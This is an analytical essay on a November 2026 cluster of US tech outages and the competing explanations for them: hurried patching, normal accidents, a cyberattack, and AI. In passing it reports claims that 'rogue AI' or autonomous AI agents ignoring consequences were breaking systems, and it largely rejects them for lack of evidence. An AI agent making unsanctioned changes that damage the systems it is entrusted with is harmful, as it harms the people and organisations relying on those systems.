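The warning was sensible, and promising that the outages were over would have been worse. But it is a weak test of the patching account. Large systems fail every year for many reasons, so the next outage would seem to confirm Clayton's prediction whatever its cause. A better test would be whether failures cluster shortly after patches and upgrades, and happen more often in organisations that make more of them. Most of the records needed for that comparison are available only to the organisations themselves.

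### A new cyber director and a wider programme

On Thursday 19 November, the day after the hearing, the White House also replaced the national cyber director, who advises the president and coordinates cyber policy across the federal government. Sean Cairncross, a former executive at the Republican National Committee, had held the post since August 2025. Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, took over as acting director.

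The White House provided no details about the departure, according to Inquisitr. One unnamed source told ABC News that Trump believed Cairncross "lacked the strong cyber credentials to perform the job" (*White House replaces national cyber director amid widespread tech outages*, 2026). *Trump replaces cyber chief after week of Tech Chaos* (Hanson, 2026) cites a report by the news site Axios in which two unnamed White House officials said that Stephen Miller, Trump's chief of staff, had pushed Cairncross out. Two other sources told Axios that the departure was amicable.

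None of these explanations mentions the outages. The complaint about credentials doesn't explain the timing, because Cairncross had the same background when he took the job. The Senate calendar is a more convincing reason. The post needs Senate confirmation, and Democrats were due to take control in January, so a vacancy in November gave the White House a few weeks to get its own choice approved. Inquisitr also describes a quarrel over AI policy, in which Cairncross thought the Treasury had become too involved, while Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and his allies thought Cairncross lacked urgency. The outages may have hastened a change that the White House already wanted, but no source said so.

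Davies took up the same themes as Clayton and Andersen, writing that the country could dominate in cyberspace "only if we modernize and drive resilience into the foundations" it depends on (Matishak, 2026, *Cyber Director Cairncross out as White House resets cyber leadership*). On the day Cairncross left, Trump's nominee for another senior cyber post, director of CISA, appeared before a Senate committee. The nominee, Michael LoSapio, a security executive at the data company Palantir, refused to answer questions about who had won the 2020 presidential election, and a Republican and a Democratic senator each said they would place a hold on his nomination. CISA, which had also lost staff to budget cuts, therefore still had only an acting director.

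The White House announced a wider programme on the evening of 25 November, the day before Thanksgiving. Its *President Trump Unleashes Whole-of-Government Effort to Protect America’s Critical Infrastructure* (2026) describes a coordinated effort, at Trump's direction, to modernise federal systems. Earlier that day, Arcand's *How the White House Is Leveling Up Cybersecurity Efforts* (2026) had described several measures, including new hires, new leadership and work by the Justice Department and the FBI.

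If the patching account is right, modernisation is a natural response, but it would also bring more of the upgrades that, by Clayton's reasoning, cause outages. Federal agencies can test and schedule their own upgrades, so the programme could make another failure like the FAA's less likely. It would have less effect on Microsoft and JPMorgan Chase, which decide when and how to change their own systems.

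## Fortune's reading: an administration starting to admit that AI was breaking systems

Fortune published Lichtenberg's article at noon on Tuesday 17 November, the day after Mullin spoke to Hannity and the day before the White House issued its release. Lichtenberg treated the interview as news about the whole administration, because a cabinet member had raised AI as a cause while the organisations whose systems had failed were all blaming something else.

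There is a good case for this reading. Microsoft had said that AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) had nothing to do with its outage, and Chase had blamed a software bug. Duffy had maintained that AI was not to blame for the ground stop, so Tangermann thought Mullin had directly contradicted him. Mullin had also already spoken to CISA, and he could have told Hannity only what the agency had found. Instead he brought up the contact's theory and partly endorsed it.

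The theory was also awkward for the administration, because Trump had spent the autumn renaming AI to make it sound more impressive. A cabinet secretary had little to gain by suggesting that AI was breaking banks and email. People usually give more weight to a statement that embarrasses the speaker, since few officials would invent one.

But that rule works best when the speaker knows the facts. A manager who admits that the company's brakes are faulty is convincing because the manager has presumably seen the test results. Mullin had only his contact's word for the AI theory. His remark is good evidence that a senior official thought AI could be responsible, but much weaker evidence that AI caused the outages.

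### Three headlines for one article

Fortune gave the article three different headlines. On the article page, it wrote that the White House was "starting to admit" that readers' bank accounts and airline tickets were "under attack from rogue AI". The social media version began the same way but described AI as "breaking the internet, from bank accounts to airlines". The title for browsers and search engines was the much milder "Homeland Security chief floats AI as the cause of outages".

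The headline on the page is the hardest to defend. It refers to an attack, which implies an attacker, and "rogue" suggests a program that has turned against its owners. The contact had described neither an attacker nor such a program, and Lichtenberg writes further down that Mullin "played the threat down".

"Breaking the internet" leaves out the attack and the rogue machine, but it still treats AI as responsible, because people can only "admit" something that is true. The search title avoids this problem by using "float", which means to put an idea forward without vouching for it. That is close to what Mullin did, and the title names him rather than the White House. Like the other two, it leaves out the contact.

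The article is more careful than any of the headlines, and anyone who read to the end would have doubted the headline. Lichtenberg gave the explanations from the FAA, Microsoft and Chase their own section, noted that none of them blamed AI, and thought Mullin's description resembled those explanations.

Many people probably didn't read that far. Fortune's website listed the article first among its trending stories, under the "rogue AI" headline, so visitors who came for something else saw the accusation without the denials.

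### Gary Marcus

Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University and a prominent critic of the AI industry, had already described Mullin as making an admission that morning, a few hours before Lichtenberg's article appeared in Fortune. In his post *Wake up! America's infrastructure is melting*, Marcus (2026) wrote that Mullin "finally broke ranks" and acknowledged that AI "might well be part of many of these outages". Lichtenberg repeated this and wrote that Marcus counted the interview as a turning point.

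"Might well be part of" is a fair summary of a theory that Mullin found plausible. "Acknowledged" has the same fault as "admit", and "broke ranks" implies that other officials privately held the same view, though Marcus offered no evidence that they did.

Marcus suspected AI before Mullin said anything. In October, Marcus (2026), in *Breaking news*, passed on a report by the news site Axios about AI agents and American banks, and wondered which piece of infrastructure would be next. On 13 November, the day of the ground stop, Marcus (2026), in *The great Generative AI unraveling*, wrote that nobody would be surprised if code written by AI lay behind the Microsoft outage. Marcus was consistent, but Marcus and the contact were both reasoning from what they already believed about AI, so their agreement does not amount to two independent findings.

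The post of 17 November describes three ways in which AI could be causing trouble:

- People with little experience use AI to write software that they do not understand, a practice known as vibe coding. Marcus thought this was "probably" behind some of the recent problems.
- AI agents with unrestricted access to the internet do damage because they follow instructions poorly and take no account of the consequences.
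- Criminals and foreign governments use AI to attack.

Vibe coding comes closest to what the contact had described, though the contact was talking about programs that repair themselves, while Marcus was talking about people who trust AI-written code too readily. The third possibility contradicts what Mullin said about cyberattacks. Marcus did not link any of the three possibilities to a particular outage, and he conceded that "we don't really know" how much of the trouble was due to malice and how much to incompetence.

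The post also mixes the outages with a real attack. Hackers had reportedly put malicious code on the websites of 178 organisations through Optimizely, whose software the sites used, to steal credit card details. Marcus said this looked "even more serious" than the outages and called a prediction of the largest cyberattack in history "largely correct". The attack may have been a serious crime, but it has no bearing on why Microsoft's email or the FAA's network failed.

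Marcus was more cautious in remarks to Fortune. "I certainly have the same intuition as Mullin's contact," he told Lichtenberg, but neither he nor the contact had offered more than an intuition. Marcus also doubted that anyone had fully investigated the failures, which was reasonable because the FAA and its contractor were still looking for the root cause. His doubt that the public was getting "full candor" is harder to assess. A company that had let an AI tool break its systems would have good reason to call the result a software bug, and that description might be accurate. But people can hold this kind of suspicion despite any denial, so it needs some independent check.

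Marcus suggested that outside researchers might be able to do forensic work from public logs, which are computer records anyone can inspect, as some had done after incidents involving OpenAI. This could help in a few cases, because public logs may show when a service stopped responding or how traffic moved around it. But they are unlikely to show who or what wrote a faulty line of code inside JPMorgan Chase. The bank's own change records would be far more useful for that. Marcus had a personal reason to want an answer, having spent almost 48 hours stuck in Newark partly because of the ground stop.

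### Perrow's "normal accidents"

After Mullin's comparison with a house, Lichtenberg turned to *Normal Accidents*, a 1984 book by the Yale sociologist Charles Perrow. Following the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power plant, Perrow argued that the way some systems are built makes serious accidents inevitable, even when everyone involved is trying to be careful.

Systems are prone to such accidents when they are complex and tightly coupled. Perrow used "complexity" to mean that parts can affect one another in ways that nobody planned or can easily see. Tight coupling means there is no slack between the parts, so trouble in one passes straight to the next. The encyclopedia entry *Normal Accidents* explains that two parts can fail together without causing a normal accident if people have enough time to solve the problem before it becomes critical.

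Perrow distinguished these accidents from ordinary breakdowns by whether the system's designers had anticipated how the failures would interact, according to Psych Safety's *Normal Accidents*, a summary of the book. If a pump breaks and the plant shuts down as designed, that is a component failure. If the broken pump instead sets off a false alarm that leads an operator to close the wrong valve, no single fault explains the result, and Perrow would look for the cause in how the parts were connected.

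The theory applies to software as well as power plants. In a postscript to a later edition of *Normal Accidents*, Perrow examined the Y2K problem, in which old programs that stored years as two digits might mistake 2000 for 1900. Princeton University Press's description of the book calls the problem, in Perrow's terms, the "quintessential 'Normal Accident'" of the time. Storing two digits was a sensible way to save scarce memory, but decades later nobody could be sure which other systems depended on that shortcut.

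The ground stop looks like the same kind of accident. *United States* (Santi, 2026), a commentary by the economist Michel Santi, describes a subcontractor replacing an old router in El Dorado, an Arkansas town of 22,000 people, a kind of job technicians do thousands of times a year. This time the new router flooded the FAA's network with more data than older equipment elsewhere could handle. The failure came from connecting a router that might have worked well on a modern network to old equipment that had worked for years without it.

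Microsoft gave a similar explanation, blaming a combination of heavier traffic, reduced server capacity and a bug that had gone unnoticed since July. The bug apparently didn't matter until the other two conditions arose.

Neither account requires AI. In both, small faults and routine changes combined in a system with too little slack to contain them. Brett Goldstein, a former Pentagon official who teaches at Vanderbilt University, reached much the same view without blaming AI. He argued that each incident showed how a "small piece" can bring down a large system (Backus, 2026, *Tech outages are “gentle” compared to what could come*). He worried that an adversary would try to do deliberately "what a contractor did by accident".

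Perrow's argument also makes blaming the contractor less satisfying. Duffy had attributed the ground stop to "contractor error or a faulty piece of equipment". Perrow regarded "human error" as a convenient catch-all that investigators use when they cannot otherwise explain an accident. Even if a technician in El Dorado did make a mistake, that would not explain why a mistake at one radio site could disrupt 17 control centres.

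Perrow used "normal" to mean that such accidents are inevitable, not that they are common. His theory can explain why a network like the FAA's would fail one day, but not why it failed in the same week as Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase and the NSA. Something else must explain the timing, such as a rise in the number of changes or coincidence. The security journalist Zack Whittaker emphasised decades of underinvestment and technical debt, the term for shortcuts and postponed repairs that make software harder to maintain. The title of his article, *Outages keep piling up. Or are we just noticing them more?* (Whittaker, 2026), raises another possibility, that one dramatic failure makes people notice the next.

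Perrow's argument does not rule out AI either. A tool that rewrites code adds interactions that nobody planned, and if it works quickly, engineers have less time to step in. The contact's theory could describe a normal accident in which one of the parts is an AI program. But a small change spreading a long way is not evidence that a machine made it.

### The follow-ups

Fortune's account changed within four hours. That afternoon, *Mullin floated superintelligence. The FAA is blaming the hardware* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reported that the FAA had stopped installing the new Juniper Networks routers and had switched off those already running. The air traffic system went back to Cisco routers that were about 25 years old. The FAA said the flood of data amounted to 1,000 connection attempts every four to five seconds.

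Lichtenberg thought that the FAA's decision "points at hardware". Going back to 25-year-old equipment does show that the agency suspected the newer equipment. But the FAA also said it had not determined the root cause, and switching off a suspect device is a sensible precaution even if it turns out not to be the cause. A fault in a router's software or settings would have led to the same decision.

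The follow-up also gave more space to people who rejected the AI theory. FAA administrator Bryan Bedford had told reporters on Saturday that the agency saw "zero evidence of anything AI-related". Delta Air Lines chief executive Ed Bastian blamed faulty equipment and human error and said there was no evidence of an AI trigger. Delta had lost money because of the ground stop, so Bastian had no obvious reason to protect the FAA, but he also had no access to its investigation.

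This removed much of the support for the "airline tickets" half of the morning's headline, but it did not weaken the contact's theory about Microsoft and the banks. Lichtenberg now wrote plainly that Mullin was "relaying a theory", which was an improvement, but he still attributed the contact's key sentence to Mullin. He also wrote that Mullin "meant superintelligence", although the morning article had explained SI correctly.

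By Wednesday morning, Lichtenberg had shifted his explanation from AI breaking systems to people breaking them while fixing flaws that AI had found. Lichtenberg (2026), in *‘This, I’m sorry to say, is just the opening chapter’*, centered the new account on Nicole Perlroth, a former New York Times cybersecurity reporter whose long X post about the "vulnpocalypse" drew more than a million views. Like Warner, she blamed hurried patching of the growing number of vulnerabilities that AI was finding, but she added that this did not contradict officials who blamed most of the trouble on "screwy updates".

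Lichtenberg checked her argument against published counts, which support part of it. Security researchers record each publicly known vulnerability in a shared catalogue under a CVE number. One recount found 89,849 new entries from January to October 2026, against 39,638 in the same months of 2025. A researcher at the security company VulnCheck said that AI was driving most of the increase, but the entries do not record whether AI found the flaw. The number of flaws that called for urgent patching, which are the most likely to make an organisation hurry, had also grown much less.

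Perlroth's figure for the speed of attacks was more alarming than the public data. She wrote that the mean time to exploit a vulnerability had fallen to "negative seven days", meaning that, on average, attackers struck a week before a fix existed. VulnCheck found a median of 80 days between a flaw's publication and its first use in an attack, down from 120 in 2025. The two figures are not directly comparable, because a few early attacks can pull a mean down sharply while barely moving a median. Both figures have fallen, which suggests that defenders have less time than before.

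Perlroth soon thought that events had proved her right. McAfee (2026), in *Cyber expert's ominous 'world is ending' answer on outages spooks Washington*, writes that she cited a Washington Sun report that night, based on three anonymous sources. According to the report, bank executives and the NSA had told members of Congress that the outages came from attempts to fix weaknesses AI models had found. Hochstein (2026), who writes about software failures, was less convinced. *Incidents in the news* lists nine incidents from that week, and Hochstein found explicit reporting of vulnerability patching in only one, the NSA's.

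Fortune's later coverage moved further from the rogue AI explanation. In an 18 November headline, Fortune blamed "flawed patches across the internet", and two days later it ran a commentary about the FAA knowing that 51 of its 138 systems were unsustainable. Both appear in *Outage*, the magazine's running list of articles on the subject. On 23 November, the list still included Lichtenberg's first article, with "under attack from rogue AI" in the headline.

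## Public reaction: ridicule, suspicion of a cyberattack, and anger over cuts

Many people who commented publicly thought officials either did not know what had gone wrong or would not say. Few were as generous as Fortune's headline, which credited the White House with beginning to tell the truth about AI.

### "One guy"

The ridicule started within hours of the Hannity interview. In *‘Brain Mush’*, an article for the media news site Mediaite, Gilmour (2026) collected posts from journalists, commentators and a congressman, most of whom objected to Mullin's source. Brian Stelter of CNN complained that the Homeland Security secretary was passing one man's speculation to millions of Fox viewers. The journalist S.V. Dáte asked whether the contact was "the guy from Best Buy installing his Roku" (a TV streaming device).

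Laura Rozen, a foreign policy reporter, asked more seriously whether nobody in the department Mullin runs could have told him what had happened. Mullin said he had asked CISA, but it had no cause to give him. He could have accurately said that investigators were still looking for one.

Megyn Kelly, a conservative commentator and former Fox News host, was the harshest critic. On her show on Tuesday 17 November, she said that Mullin "seems like an idiot" and that she had "less than zero" faith in him. But Backus reports that Kelly also thought the interview looked like a moment of honesty. She objected to him giving such a poorly sourced explanation on cable news, especially as the head of what she called "a very serious agency".

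Her concession is fair. Mullin told viewers roughly where he had got the theory and did not pretend that it came from his department. Other conservatives spent the same day demanding more openness from the administration, and he had been more open than most of his colleagues. But they wanted government information that they did not have, and Mullin could offer only his contact's opinion.

On the cable channel MS NOW, the host Stephanie Ruhle and her panel were discussing the administration's changing explanations for the airport trouble when they heard Mullin's remarks read out word for word. According to Raw Story's *'Madness'* (2026), the panellists went from disbelief to laughter. Jim Acosta, a former CNN correspondent, thought the interview showed an administration out of its depth. Raw Story's *'Wheels are coming off'* (2026), which relayed his comments, called Mullin's claims a "scary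 admission" in its headline and wrongly reported that he had blamed AI, the same error Fortune made.

The criticism crossed party lines. The conservative writer Daniel Horowitz reacted to the clip with one word, "Ouch". Ryan Goodman, a law professor at New York University, wrote that this was "not a partisan issue" and that Hannity seemed unsettled too.

Gilmour understated Mullin's support for the theory, the opposite of most reporters' mistake. He wrote in his first sentence that Mullin admitted the theory "barely sounded plausible", but later in the article he correctly quoted Mullin as saying that it "kind of makes sense to me".

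### Mockery of "SI"

The government's new term, "SI", also drew complaints. Ted Lieu, the California congressman who expects Congress to give it a narrower meaning, wrote that "no normal person calls it SI". Lieu, who has a degree in computer science, listed AI as a possible cause of the outages, along with ordinary software bugs and old equipment. He asked the administration to get some facts "before just saying stuff".

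The data analyst Nate Silver thought it was stupid to use a less familiar term when trying to communicate clearly. He had a point, since a viewer who hadn't heard of the executive order might not have known that Mullin was talking about AI.

Silver's post also shows how quickly accounts of the remark began to omit the contact. He asked what the government was doing about the outages if it "thinks AI" was behind all of them. The government had not said that. Silver had attributed to the whole administration a private theory that one cabinet member found plausible. He posted on the night of the interview or early the next morning, before Fortune had published anything.

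### Commentators who found the theory plausible

A smaller number of people took Mullin's remarks seriously. Matt Margolis of PJ Media called the theory "kind of unsettling" in his headline, and Gary Marcus shared the contact's intuition. Neither had evidence from inside the failed systems.

Griffing (2026), in *‘Must Read!’ Fox News and CNN NatSec Gurus BOTH Recommend the Same*, reports that national security journalists at Fox and CNN recommended the same outside expert's explanation of the outages, and that Brit Hume, Fox News' chief political analyst, called it "disturbing, but quite plausible". Hume was responding to the expert, not to the Hannity interview, so his comment should not count as support for Mullin's contact. The recommendations do suggest that by 18 November people at both networks wanted a fuller explanation than officials had given.

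### The suspicion that officials were hiding an attack

Laura Loomer, an activist and one of Trump's best-known supporters, made the most definite accusation. "Our leaders are lying to us," she wrote on X on 17 November, calling the outages a coordinated cyberattack and urging Trump to return from Asia. Apple services including iCloud and Apple Pay had just developed faults too, which the company blamed on an internal update.

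In other posts, Loomer blamed a foreign adversary and wrote that she felt "something very bad" would happen that week. *MAGA Loyalist Sends Trump Dire Warning Amid Outage Meltdown* (Rosciglione, 2026) quotes her as saying that she had watched Trump take questions in the Philippines that morning and had never seen him look more concerned. Rosciglione thought he did not seem concerned at all. Loomer offered no other evidence, and Trump's expression is a poor guide to what caused the outages.

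Most of the conservatives who complained that day did not allege an attack. Tricia McLaughlin, a spokesperson for Mullin's department earlier in Trump's term, wrote that "Americans aren't stupid" and deserved to know what was going on. Senator Rick Scott of Florida said people felt they were "not getting the whole story". Karoline Leavitt advised the White House that "transparency is key". All three wanted information, but none said what they expected it to show.

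*MAGA questions Trump administration after wave of tech outages* (Matthews, 2026), a Newsweek article, reports that Senator John Kennedy of Louisiana told the celebrity news site TMZ he believed hackers were behind some of the disruptions, though he acknowledged that he had no evidence of coordination. Rosciglione reports that the Fox News anchor John Roberts also suggested that something "nefarious" might be happening. According to Matthews, House Democratic leader Hakeem Jeffries said it was unclear whether the failures were all infrastructure problems or some were malicious, and he asked for a briefing for both chambers of Congress.

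Some people close to Trump also complained, calling the administration's response "halting" in private and in public, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Political Wire's *Cascade of Outages Triggers Conspiracy Theories* (2026).

### The argument from coincidence

The suspicion came mostly from the timing. Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri told reporters, "If this is all coincidence, it's like the greatest coincidence in the history of ..." Meghan McCain, commentator and daughter of the late Senator John McCain, wrote that nobody who had lived through Covid would believe it was a coincidence.

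Hawley was right that a cluster of major failures calls for an explanation. Besides an attack or pure chance, the rush to patch that Clayton described could also produce a cluster, much as ice can cause several crashes on the same morning. Officials might have persuaded more people like Hawley if they had stressed this instead of calling the failures "unrelated".

The list of outages also grew as people looked for more. United's fault on 16 November delayed around 150 flights, and a bad update caused Apple's. Either might have been a minor story in an ordinary week, but reporters added both to the list after the ground stop. Each addition made coincidence seem less likely to people who counted incidents without considering how serious they were.

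A real attack through Optimizely's website software added to the confusion. Researchers found it the same day that Chase and United had problems, and it affected organisations including CNN, Zoom, HSBC and Salesforce. According to Matthews, the hackers exploited a flaw in how Optimizely registered accounts, which let them pose as a customer's administrator without stealing a password. Besides copying card details, their code could redirect cryptocurrency to the hackers' wallets.

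Reports that week that hackers had hit more than a hundred well-known organisations were true, but Matthews found no evidence connecting the attack to the outages. The Optimizely hackers wanted the websites to keep working, because they could not collect card numbers from a site that was down. Optimizely closed the flaw and hired the security company Mandiant to investigate.

### Why an outage can look like an attack

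Someone locked out of a bank account sees the same error message whether a hacker or a software update caused the outage. The bank's engineers may not know much more in the first hour. They can see that a service has stopped responding, but to find out why, they have to check records of recent changes, logins and traffic, and their first job is usually to restore the service.

Some accidents produce the same symptoms as an attack. In a denial-of-service attack, a hacker sends a system so many requests that it cannot answer real users. The FAA's new router in Arkansas apparently did much the same thing when it flooded the network with connection attempts. An engineer looking only at the traffic could have suspected either an attack or an accident. To tell which, the engineer would need to know where the requests came from and whether someone had just installed new equipment there.

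Early statements therefore tend to be vague. Microsoft first attributed its failure to a "technical issue", which would be true of almost any outage. A company that doesn't yet know the cause would normally be this vague, but one hiding a break-in could use the same phrase, so it doesn't reassure people who are already suspicious. The organisations gave better evidence later, when they described particular bugs, routers and upgrades that other people could ask about.

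Sean Connery, a cybersecurity expert, told Newsweek that scammers could exploit the uncertainty by sending bank customers fake messages about the outage and asking them to verify their accounts. The outage might be an accident, he said, but "a scam that follows it could cost you real money".

### What the polls found

Suspicion of an attack was common well beyond social media. Rasmussen Reports' *Tech Troubles*, published on 24 November, found that 46% of likely voters thought the problems were part of a coordinated cyberattack on American infrastructure, 28% thought they were just a coincidence, and 26% were not sure. Rasmussen surveyed 1,050 people by telephone and online on 18, 19 and 22 November. The margin of sampling error was three percentage points, so the 18-point gap between the first two groups is much too large to be due to sampling error.

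The result is worse for the administration because officials had already denied an attack. Clayton and Rubio did so on 17 November, and three officials did so before Congress on the first day of the survey. Nearly half of the voters still suspected an attack, though some of them may not have heard the denials.

But the reported answers leave out the government's own explanation, that hurried patching had caused a run of separate accidents. A voter who accepted this might not have wanted to call the outages "just a coincidence", and would not have called them an attack. A voter who agreed with Mullin's contact had no obvious choice either. Some of these voters may have said they were not sure. Rasmussen's description of the outages also includes "over 100 websites" alongside Microsoft, Apple and the banks. If those were the Optimizely sites, as seems likely, the poll combined a real attack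 with failures that had other causes, so 46% is not a reliable measure of how many people disbelieved the official account.

*Two-thirds of Americans think major tech outages have happened more often* (YouGov, 2026) reports that 65% of respondents were very or somewhat worried about major cyberattacks on computer systems in the United States, including 27% who were very worried. The figures come from an Economist/YouGov (2026) survey of 1,623 US citizens from 20 to 23 November.

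People could worry about cyberattacks without believing that one had just happened. Someone who accepted Clayton's explanation might still worry, perhaps more than before, after learning how easily a single router could stop the country's flights. The two-thirds who had noticed more outages than usual were not necessarily right about the long-term trend, because one dramatic week of news would lead people to give the same answer.

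### Panic buying at Costco

The investment firm Mizuho Securities reported that customers of Costco, the warehouse chain, were buying pantry staples and generators in bulk, and it raised its target for Costco's share price from $1,100 to $1,150. This was the most widely repeated story about the public's behaviour. CBS News' *Costco sees surge in panic buying after string of tech outages* (2026) attributed the purchases to the outages.

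The dates do not fit well with the claim that the outages caused the panic buying at Costco. MATR's *Panic at the Costco* (2026), a short item on a Montana business site, reports that Mizuho dated the start of the trend to late October and that much of the buying was linked to social media rumours of a blackout. Microsoft's email did not fail until 12 November, so KFBK News Radio's *Tech Outages Spur Panic Buying At Costco* (2026) has the order backwards when it credits the outages with raising sales by 11% to 12% in late October.

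The outages may have prolonged the buying, since a person who already feared a blackout would have found the ground stop alarming. A generator is a sensible purchase for someone who expects the power to fail, but it would be little help with a fault at JPMorgan Chase. Mizuho could estimate what people bought better than why they bought it. Its report supports the claim that some shoppers were stocking up that autumn, but only weakly supports the claim that the outages were the reason.

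### CISA's lost staff

At the hearing on 18 November, lawmakers objected that the administration had weakened its own defences. CISA lost about a third of its staff in 2025. Mullin replied that new technology allowed the agency to carry out its mission.

The cuts are unlikely to have caused the outages. CISA does not install the FAA's routers or test Microsoft's upgrades, so a fully staffed agency would probably not have prevented the failures.

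The stronger version of the complaint concerns the government's ability to respond. When several large systems fail within days of each other, somebody has to contact each organisation, compare what their engineers have found and decide whether the failures have anything in common. That takes enough staff, including people the companies already know and trust. Mullin relied on CISA when he told Hannity that there was no sign of an attack, so a sceptic could reasonably ask how thoroughly a much smaller agency had been able to investigate. The FBI's separate work on the incidents partly addresses that doubt.

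Mullin's reply could be partly right. Software can sort through alerts and scan networks faster than analysts can, so an agency may be able to do some of its old work with fewer employees. But he asked the committee to trust new technology two days after repeating a theory that new technology was overwhelming the country's older systems. The number of vulnerabilities organisations had to handle had also more than doubled in a year, so CISA needed its tools to both replace the departed staff and cover the extra work.

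Not all voters wanted to spend more on the problem. Conservative HQ's *Are Tech Outages Just Glitches, Or Part Of A Plan?* also cites the Rasmussen poll's finding that 54% of Kamala Harris voters wanted Congress to fund upgrades to critical infrastructure such as air traffic control. The openly partisan site wrote "only 54%" and treated the figure as a failing of Democrats, though it is a majority. Some of the other Harris voters might have wanted better air traffic control but doubted that this administration would spend the money well. The question was also about equipment, so the result is weak evidence of whether voters wanted CISA to rehire the people it had lost.

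## Whether AI caused the failures: the evidence for each outage

The claim that AI caused an outage can mean at least four different things:

- An AI program attacked the system, on its own or on behalf of a criminal or a government.
- AI wrote or installed a change to the system, and the change went wrong.
- AI programs sent the system more traffic than it could handle.
- AI found vulnerabilities, and people broke the system while hurrying to patch them.

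Mullin's contact mainly described AI-made changes, while Warner and Perlroth blamed hurried patching. AI may never touch a system that fails because of hurried patching, whereas in an attack, a bad change or an overload, an AI program acts on the system that fails.

Whether AI "caused" an outage of this kind depends partly on what "caused" means. If someone used AI to find a flaw and a technician then installed the patch badly, the technician would not have been installing it that week without AI. But the flaw was already there, and an attacker might have found it later with the same tools. People could agree on all of these facts and still disagree about whether to blame AI or the technician.

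The four meanings also make official denials harder to interpret. A company that calls its outage "not cyber-related" has ruled out an attack, but an AI tool could still have written the faulty code.

### The FAA: a flood from two sites

Of the four major outages, the ground stop has the fullest public explanation and the least sign of AI. Trouble spread through the FAA's network at about 3:30 p.m. Eastern time on 13 November, and flights resumed at 8:15 p.m. According to *New ground stop details emerge ahead of Duffy, FAA chief grilling* (Hanson, 2026), the FAA said in a question-and-answer page dated 15 November that its early findings on the flood of data pointed to radar equipment in Amarillo, Texas, as well as the radio facility in El Dorado, Arkansas. The network stabilized once L3Harris blocked both sites.

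If blocking two sites stopped the flood of connection attempts, it almost certainly came from those sites, not from AI agents somewhere on the internet. The flood was also small by modern standards. The FAA's figure works out to 200 to 250 attempts a second, which an ordinary web server could handle but the FAA's old equipment could not.

L3Harris said on 30 November that two types of router were incompatible, and that the recent conversion of one circuit from copper to fibre had made the problem worse. One plausible reason is that a slow copper line limits how many messages a malfunctioning device can send, and fibre removes that limit. News 12 Westchester's *Cause of nationwide FAA ground stop identified, contractor says* (2026) traces the problem to an upgrade at the Arkansas facility. L3Harris said it had taken steps to prevent a repeat and asked the manufacturer to change its software.

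Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE), which owns Juniper Networks, disagreed. Its chief executive, Antonio Neri, said the device was not a router but a "Circuit to Packet" platform, and that it had worked as L3Harris configured it (Ryan, 2026, *L3Harris Says It Has Identified Cause of Nationwide FAA Outage*). He added that the device had been running a multicasting feature that it did not need for its job. Multicasting sends copies of one message to many recipients, so it could help explain how a fault at one or two sites reached 17 control centres.

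This quarrel is useful evidence about whether AI was involved, because L3Harris and HPE each had a reason to expose the other's mistakes, even though Marcus doubted that the companies were being fully candid. If HPE had known that an AI tool chose L3Harris's settings, or L3Harris had known that one wrote Juniper's software, it would have gained by saying so. Neither company mentioned AI in the statements that Hanson and Ryan report.

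A human mistake could also have done this much damage. An FAA outage in 2009 delayed 820 flights, and the Transportation Department's inspector general traced it to a router misconfigured by a technician from Harris, now part of L3Harris.

On 1 December the FAA's page still listed the root cause as under investigation, and the agency declined to comment on L3Harris's findings. Its administrator, Bryan Bedford, was due to testify to a House subcommittee that day. The investigators might yet blame the settings more than the software, or the reverse. Neither finding would implicate AI unless they also found that an AI tool had produced the faulty part. Bedford had already said there was no evidence of anything related to AI.

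Hurried patching does not fit the evidence either. L3Harris was replacing copper lines in a long upgrade programme because they were becoming impossible to support, and more than 70% of the replacement work was finished. None of the parties has described the El Dorado job as an urgent response to a vulnerability.

### Microsoft: a bug from July

The Windows defect that Microsoft blamed had arrived in July with an update for the gateway servers, which pass users' traffic to Exchange Online and other services. In its final report, Microsoft (2026) said the defect affected only a configuration that Exchange Online used and was not in the standard version of Windows.

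Constantin (2026) explains in *Microsoft blames its Microsoft 365 outage on a dormant July bug* that the defect caused lock contention. A lock lets only one task at a time change a shared piece of data, while other tasks wait. Under heavy traffic, the waiting tasks used up a server's processing power and memory until it stopped responding. The problem is worse on newer machines because they have more processor cores, which let more tasks compete for the same lock. Microsoft had concentrated its load tests on weaker machines with fewer cores, so the update passed.

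Three conditions then exposed the defect. Planned maintenance had reduced the number of available servers, Teams traffic had moved to the Exchange Online gateways, and North American traffic was at its daily peak. A preliminary report put the missing capacity at almost 14%, which would have left each remaining server with about 16% more work than usual. Microsoft said its servers could normally have handled all three conditions together.

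Its automated systems then made the outage worse by sending traffic from each unresponsive server to a healthy one, which soon failed in the same way. At the worst point, more than 80% of the servers were unresponsive. Spreading all the traffic across the rest would have given each more than five times its usual share.

The Teams traffic had moved just after 8 p.m. New York time on Wednesday 11 November, according to The Straits Times' *Microsoft bug undetected since July triggered worldwide outage* (2026). Servers failed here and there overnight, but Microsoft did not realise it had a serious problem until 11:30 the next morning. Its engineers tried undoing recent updates, but this had no effect because the bug was months old, so they had to write a new update that restored the earlier code.

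That failed attempt is strong evidence that a hurried November patch did not introduce the bug, since undoing such a patch should have helped. Urgent patching could have contributed to the server shortage if it was part of the planned maintenance, but Microsoft said the shortage would have been harmless without the July defect.

It is unclear whether the July update was a security patch. Slashdot's *Microsoft Blames Monster Email Outage On Software Defect Introduced In July Fix* (2026) quotes at length from an article in The Register that calls the update a "fix", but programmers use that word for any repair, and none of the quoted passages mentions a vulnerability. Even if the update did close one, it had been running for months, so the outage would be a poor example of an organisation breaking its systems in a rush.

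Lichtenberg reported that Microsoft denied that a cyberattack or AI agents were involved. That denial rules out an agent editing the servers in November, the kind of event Mullin's contact seemed to have in mind. It leaves open whether AI wrote any of the July update, because a Microsoft programmer could have used an AI coding assistant without making the denial false. Nobody has produced evidence of this, though, and the testing that missed the bug would have been inadequate whoever wrote the code.

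There is little reason to suspect extra traffic from AI either. The surge came from Teams, and the preliminary report did not describe its size as unusual.

### JPMorgan Chase: a release on the day of the outage

Chase has disclosed much less. The bank first acknowledged a technical issue, according to *JPMorgan Chase systems recovering following hourslong nationwide technical outage* (Mack, Casiano and Curto, 2026). It later said the software bug was "in an on-premise hardware system", in a statement quoted in Slashdot's *JPMorgan Chase Glitch Disrupts Online Banking Across Major US Banks* (2026). On-premise equipment is in an organisation's own buildings rather than in a data centre rented from a company such as Amazon or Microsoft.

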